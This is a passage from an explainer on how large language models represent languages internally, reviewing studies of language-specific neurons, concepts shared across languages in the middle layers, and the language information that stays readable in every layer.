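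The distribution-based method also selected 989 of LAPE's 4,587 neurons. Replacing these 989 raised the loss, on average across languages, more than twice as much as replacing the other 3,598. About 74% of the 989 are in the last quarter of the layers and 5% are in the first quarter, so in Llama 3.1 the late cluster contains most of the language neurons with a demonstrated effect.

The early cluster in LLaMA-2 has no comparable support. The early neurons that Zhao and colleagues switched off in Vicuna mattered for reading comprehension, but the method used to select them doesn't reproduce the clusters in the feed-forward blocks. The early neurons that a model needs for a language may therefore be largely different from those that form the early cluster.

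## What the middle layers share across languages

If translations converge in the middle layers, the model must be doing something besides assembling words and selecting output tokens. Joining the tokens of a French word produces a vector for that word, but doesn't place it near the vector for its English equivalent. A model could assemble words perfectly in a hundred languages while keeping each language in a separate region and learning the same fact, such as that winter is cold, separately in each. Selecting output tokens doesn't bring languages together either, because raising the logits of French tokens works just as well if the model represents French and English in completely different ways.

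The extra step may be small. The embedding matrix could already have similar rows for "fleur" and "flower", which would leave little to do for single-token words. The MLPs that assemble a word could also write its meaning, so that assembly and alignment happen together. Or alignment could build up over many layers. Harrasse and colleagues saw links between intact words in the first layer, which suggests that some alignment happens very early, but most of the evidence for convergence comes from the middle layers.

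### Neurons that come to share a concept

The training loss doesn't directly reward a model for representing translations similarly. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) suggests that models do so because their capacity is limited. A model that lacks room for separate representations of "house", "casa" and "Haus" has to use one for all three.

They tested this on copies of BLOOM 560M, a 24-layer model, saved at different points in training. They chose 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy", collected English sentences with and without each one, and machine-translated the sentences into other languages. For each word sense and language, they kept the 500 MLP neurons whose activation best separated the two kinds of sentences.

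By the end of training, any two languages shared roughly 83 of their 500 concept neurons. Two random sets of 500 from a model of this size would share only two or three. Names and numbers, which look alike in many translations, could account for some of the overlap, but they should affect the early layers most, and Riemenschneider and Frank found little overlap there. The early layers had many concept neurons, probably because these responded to particular words or pieces of words, but most of them differed between languages. Substantial sharing appeared only in layers 10 to 17. In this model, then, recognising a concept's words and representing the concept in a form shared across languages happen at different depths.

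The same trends appeared in BLOOM 7B, where Tang and colleagues' measure shows no early cluster of language neurons. Kojima and colleagues' measure shows one in BLOOM models, so early language-specific processing may still contribute. But representations of different languages can evidently converge without a large group of early neurons that fire often and mainly for one language.

Riemenschneider and Frank also had BLOOM 560M generate text from only a start marker while they held a concept's 500 neurons at their median activation on sentences containing that concept. After 10,000 training steps, the neurons they had found with Spanish sentences about earthquakes led to Spanish text about earthquakes. After 400,000 steps, the same procedure mostly led to English text about earthquakes. Neurons found with Swahili sentences never led to Swahili text. By 400,000 steps, the concept neurons had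 largely stopped determining the language, and without other guidance the model tended to generate English or Chinese, the two most common languages in its training data.

### Moving a concept without its language

Even if languages share a few neurons, most of the representation could still depend on the language. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (first released as *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can use a concept independently of the language in which it was expressed.

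They began with two translation prompts for LLaMA-2 7B. One asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

| Layer copied (of 32) | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 13 to about 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
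| About 17 to 32 | "book" in Italian |

The output language was therefore determined before the concept, as Qian and Scherrer later found in newer models. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual questions that found the reverse, so the order may depend on the task.

This result has two possible explanations. The model might represent concepts separately from languages, or it might tie every concept to its language and translate each pair of languages in its own way. In the simplest version of the first explanation,

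vector for a word = concept + language

If the middle layers represent concepts separately from language, averaging the vectors for "book" from several languages leaves the concept intact and blends only the language parts. If each concept is tied to its language, the average should no longer represent "book" clearly.

Dumas and colleagues took five prompts with different language pairs but the same concept, and averaged the vectors at the last token of the word to be translated. They then inserted this average at the same position in a French-to-Chinese prompt. LLaMA-2 7B produced the Chinese word for "book" with a higher probability than when the vector came from a single language pair. Averaging several prompts in the same language pair gave no such improvement. The result held in six other models, including LLaMA-2 70B and Aya-23 8B. LLaMA-2 7B could also write a definition of the concept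 from the averaged vector, about as well as when given the word itself.

However, one of the five prompts translated *from* Chinese, so the average included the word the model had to produce. That could explain some of the improvement, but it can't explain the basic result, because the transfer also worked with a single German-to-Italian prompt.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (*When Meanings Meet*, 2026) avoided this problem by leaving out English and both languages of the prompt they were changing. They studied 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM 1.7B, a model for mainly European languages, using 256 pairs of nouns, and averaged vectors over up to 42 language pairs. They counted a translation as correct only if the whole word was right, since "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token. For most language pairs, the averaged vectors produced translations about as accurate as the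 model's normal ones, or more accurate, from early in training. How well a language was aligned with the shared concepts depended on its share of the training data.

Körner and colleagues read the translations and found that some of the apparent improvement wasn't better translation. The unmodified model sometimes copied the French word "coin" ("corner") into English as "coin", or chose a different sense of a word from the one in the reference. With the averaged vectors, it was more likely to translate such words or choose the expected sense. So a higher score than normal is weak evidence of a cleaner concept. But the model still had to find the right word from vectors taken entirely from other languages, which it couldn't do if its concepts were tied to those languages.

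These experiments show that a shared concept exists by about the middle of the model, but not where it forms. Dumas and colleagues replaced the word's vector in a chosen layer and every later one. The concept seems to reach the last position of the prompt only from about layer 17, so replacing the vectors from layer 1 onwards would work even if the languages had nothing in common before layer 16.

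The sharing extends beyond nouns to grammar. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) used sparse autoencoders on Llama 3 8B and Aya-23 8B and found that many languages often share features for grammatical number, gender and tense. Switching off only the multilingual features reduced the accuracy of classifiers for these properties to near chance across languages.

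### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, as Harrasse and colleagues later did, to trace which features led from each prompt to its answer.

The three computations had a common part and a part specific to the language. Features for smallness and for the idea of an opposite, both active in many languages, led to features for largeness. Separately, features for things like an opening quotation mark in French tracked the language and helped turn "large" into the right French word. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced one part at a time:

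- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", again from English, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the language features in the first few layers, and the model gave the same answer in a different language.

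The first replacement changed the answer only at about four times the features' normal strength, so the features probably capture only part of the mechanism. The sharing was also incomplete. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

The third replacement supports the idea that early language-specific units signal the language rather than translate the content. The units it changed were in the first few layers, and changing them left the rest of the computation in place. Harrasse and colleagues found similar early features in their models for prompts with quotation marks, but not consistently in other text.

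In the French prompt, the tokens of "contraire" ("opposite") together activated abstract features that respond in many languages. In the diagram, assembling the word leads directly to a shared meaning, but the diagram is simplified and may omit a stage where the model represents the French word itself.

To see how general this sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active in paragraphs on many subjects and in their French and Chinese translations, using Jaccard similarity to measure overlap. In the middle layers, translations shared far more features than unrelated paragraphs did. Features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific, which the researchers consider consistent with those layers assembling and taking apart words. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more overlap between languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and either English or French,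 which are written in a different script.

The shared features for "large" still favored English, often raising the English word's logit directly, while other languages relied more on extra features that promote specific words in a specific language. This offers another reason why English has so few language neurons in LLaMA-2 70B. If English is the default output, the model needs fewer neurons to select it, even if it never translates anything into English.

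### Language remains readable throughout

Sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors across languages, but not identical ones. Martins and Dunn found that in Llama 3.2 1B, nearly all sentences lie closest to the average vector for their own language. They used 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and the lowest share in any layer was 96.5%, for Spanish in layer 2. For TED talk transcripts, the lowest share was 92%, for French in layer 3. The languages were therefore hardest to separate near the beginning of the model rather than in the middle.

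They also trained a classifier for each layer to recognise about 200 languages. The average F1 score was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Thai, the only language in the collection written in Thai script, scored between 0.99 and 1 in every layer. Hindi, which the classifiers confused with other languages in Devanagari, scored about 0.75.

Martins and Dunn conclude that language is the main factor organising the vectors in every layer, although they don't rule out language-neutral concepts. Their first test can't establish this, because it only compares each sentence with the averages for the three languages. For example, suppose each vector has two numbers, where the first represents meaning and the second is 1 for Spanish and −1 for Portuguese. If meanings are spread evenly around zero, the two averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1). A Spanish sentence at (10, 1) counts as Spanish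 because it is 10 units from the Spanish average and 10.2 from the Portuguese one, even though it is only 2 units from its Portuguese translation at (10, −1).

In this example, every sentence is closest to its own language's average, however small the language part is, so the score would be 100% even in a model where meaning accounts for nearly everything. The result is therefore compatible with Dumas and colleagues' picture of a concept plus a language. Testing whether meaning or language matters more requires comparing a sentence with its translation and with unrelated sentences, as Tezuka and Inoue did.

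Averaging over a whole sentence also helps the classifier. Layers only add to a token's embedding, so traces of common tokens such as "que" or "der" may survive to the last layer. A single token contains less information about the language. Riemenschneider and Frank trained a classifier on one randomly chosen token per sentence in BLOOM 560M. Early in the model's training, the classifier's accuracy was high in every layer. By the end, it was 57% in the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then rose again.

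Token identity doesn't fully explain Martins and Dunn's results. They collected 70 sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They put a Portuguese or Spanish sentence before each one and averaged only the vectors of the shared sentence. The average moved towards the language of the added sentence, and it moved less in the first and last layers than in between. This is a good test because it changes the language while keeping the tokens fixed, but in the published examples the added Portuguese and Spanish sentences have different meanings, so some of the movement could reflect content.

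That evidence comes from a single small model, but larger models also retain information about the language. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that simple classifiers identify the language with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This is well before layers 24 to 28, which contain most of the model's language neurons. Bayazit and colleagues found more variation between models. In OLMo-2 7B, the languages were already clearly separate at the earliest checkpoint they tested. In LLaMA-2 7B and Aya-23 8B, the separation weakened sharply in the early layers and recovered through the middle and later ones.

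A model doesn't necessarily use all the information that a classifier can read from its internal vectors. *When Less Language is More* (2025) found that removing language-specific information from these vectors improved models' reasoning across languages, and that removing it in the middle layers helped most. So at least for reasoning, the language signal there seems unnecessary or even distracting. The model may keep it only because the late layers need it to answer in the right language.

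### How the two accounts fit

The translation account predicts that languages converge in the middle layers. The version in which languages share a space that isn't English needs only one change, which is that the shared space must be part of each vector, with the vector still carrying information about the language. The version in which the model converts everything into English is harder to reconcile with the evidence. If a French sentence became an English one in the middle layers, French should be hard to recognise there, but in Llama 3.2 1B it can be recognised almost perfectly.

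The vocabulary account is consistent with the lasting language signal, since late neurons that promote French tokens need a signal that the text is French. Convergence is harder to explain, and a version in which early layers only assemble words can't explain it at all. The version in which vocabulary work is most of what *language neurons* do is compatible with convergence if other units produce the alignment. Riemenschneider and Frank's shared concept neurons make this plausible, as do Tezuka and Inoue's early transfer neurons, most of which weren't selective for one language. But even this version doesn't predict convergence, since neither assembling words nor selecting tokens gives a reason to expect a sixth of the neurons for "earthquake" to be the same in any two languages.

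Some findings don't follow from either account. Both place language-specific processing in the first layers, yet in BLOOM 560M a token's language became harder to identify from the first layer during training. Verma and colleagues also found that language neurons for native and romanized text differ even in the middle layers, which is equally hard for both accounts to explain.

Both accounts also describe a process that runs from the first layer to the last, but languages seem to converge over the course of a text too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary results in which English and French versions of a text shared more features the longer the text was. The last sentences of translated paragraphs shared more than the first, while the reverse was true of unrelated paragraphs. The researchers think the model builds up a fuller understanding as it reads, which would mean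 that tests on single words, such as "book" and "lemon", underestimate how much the languages share.
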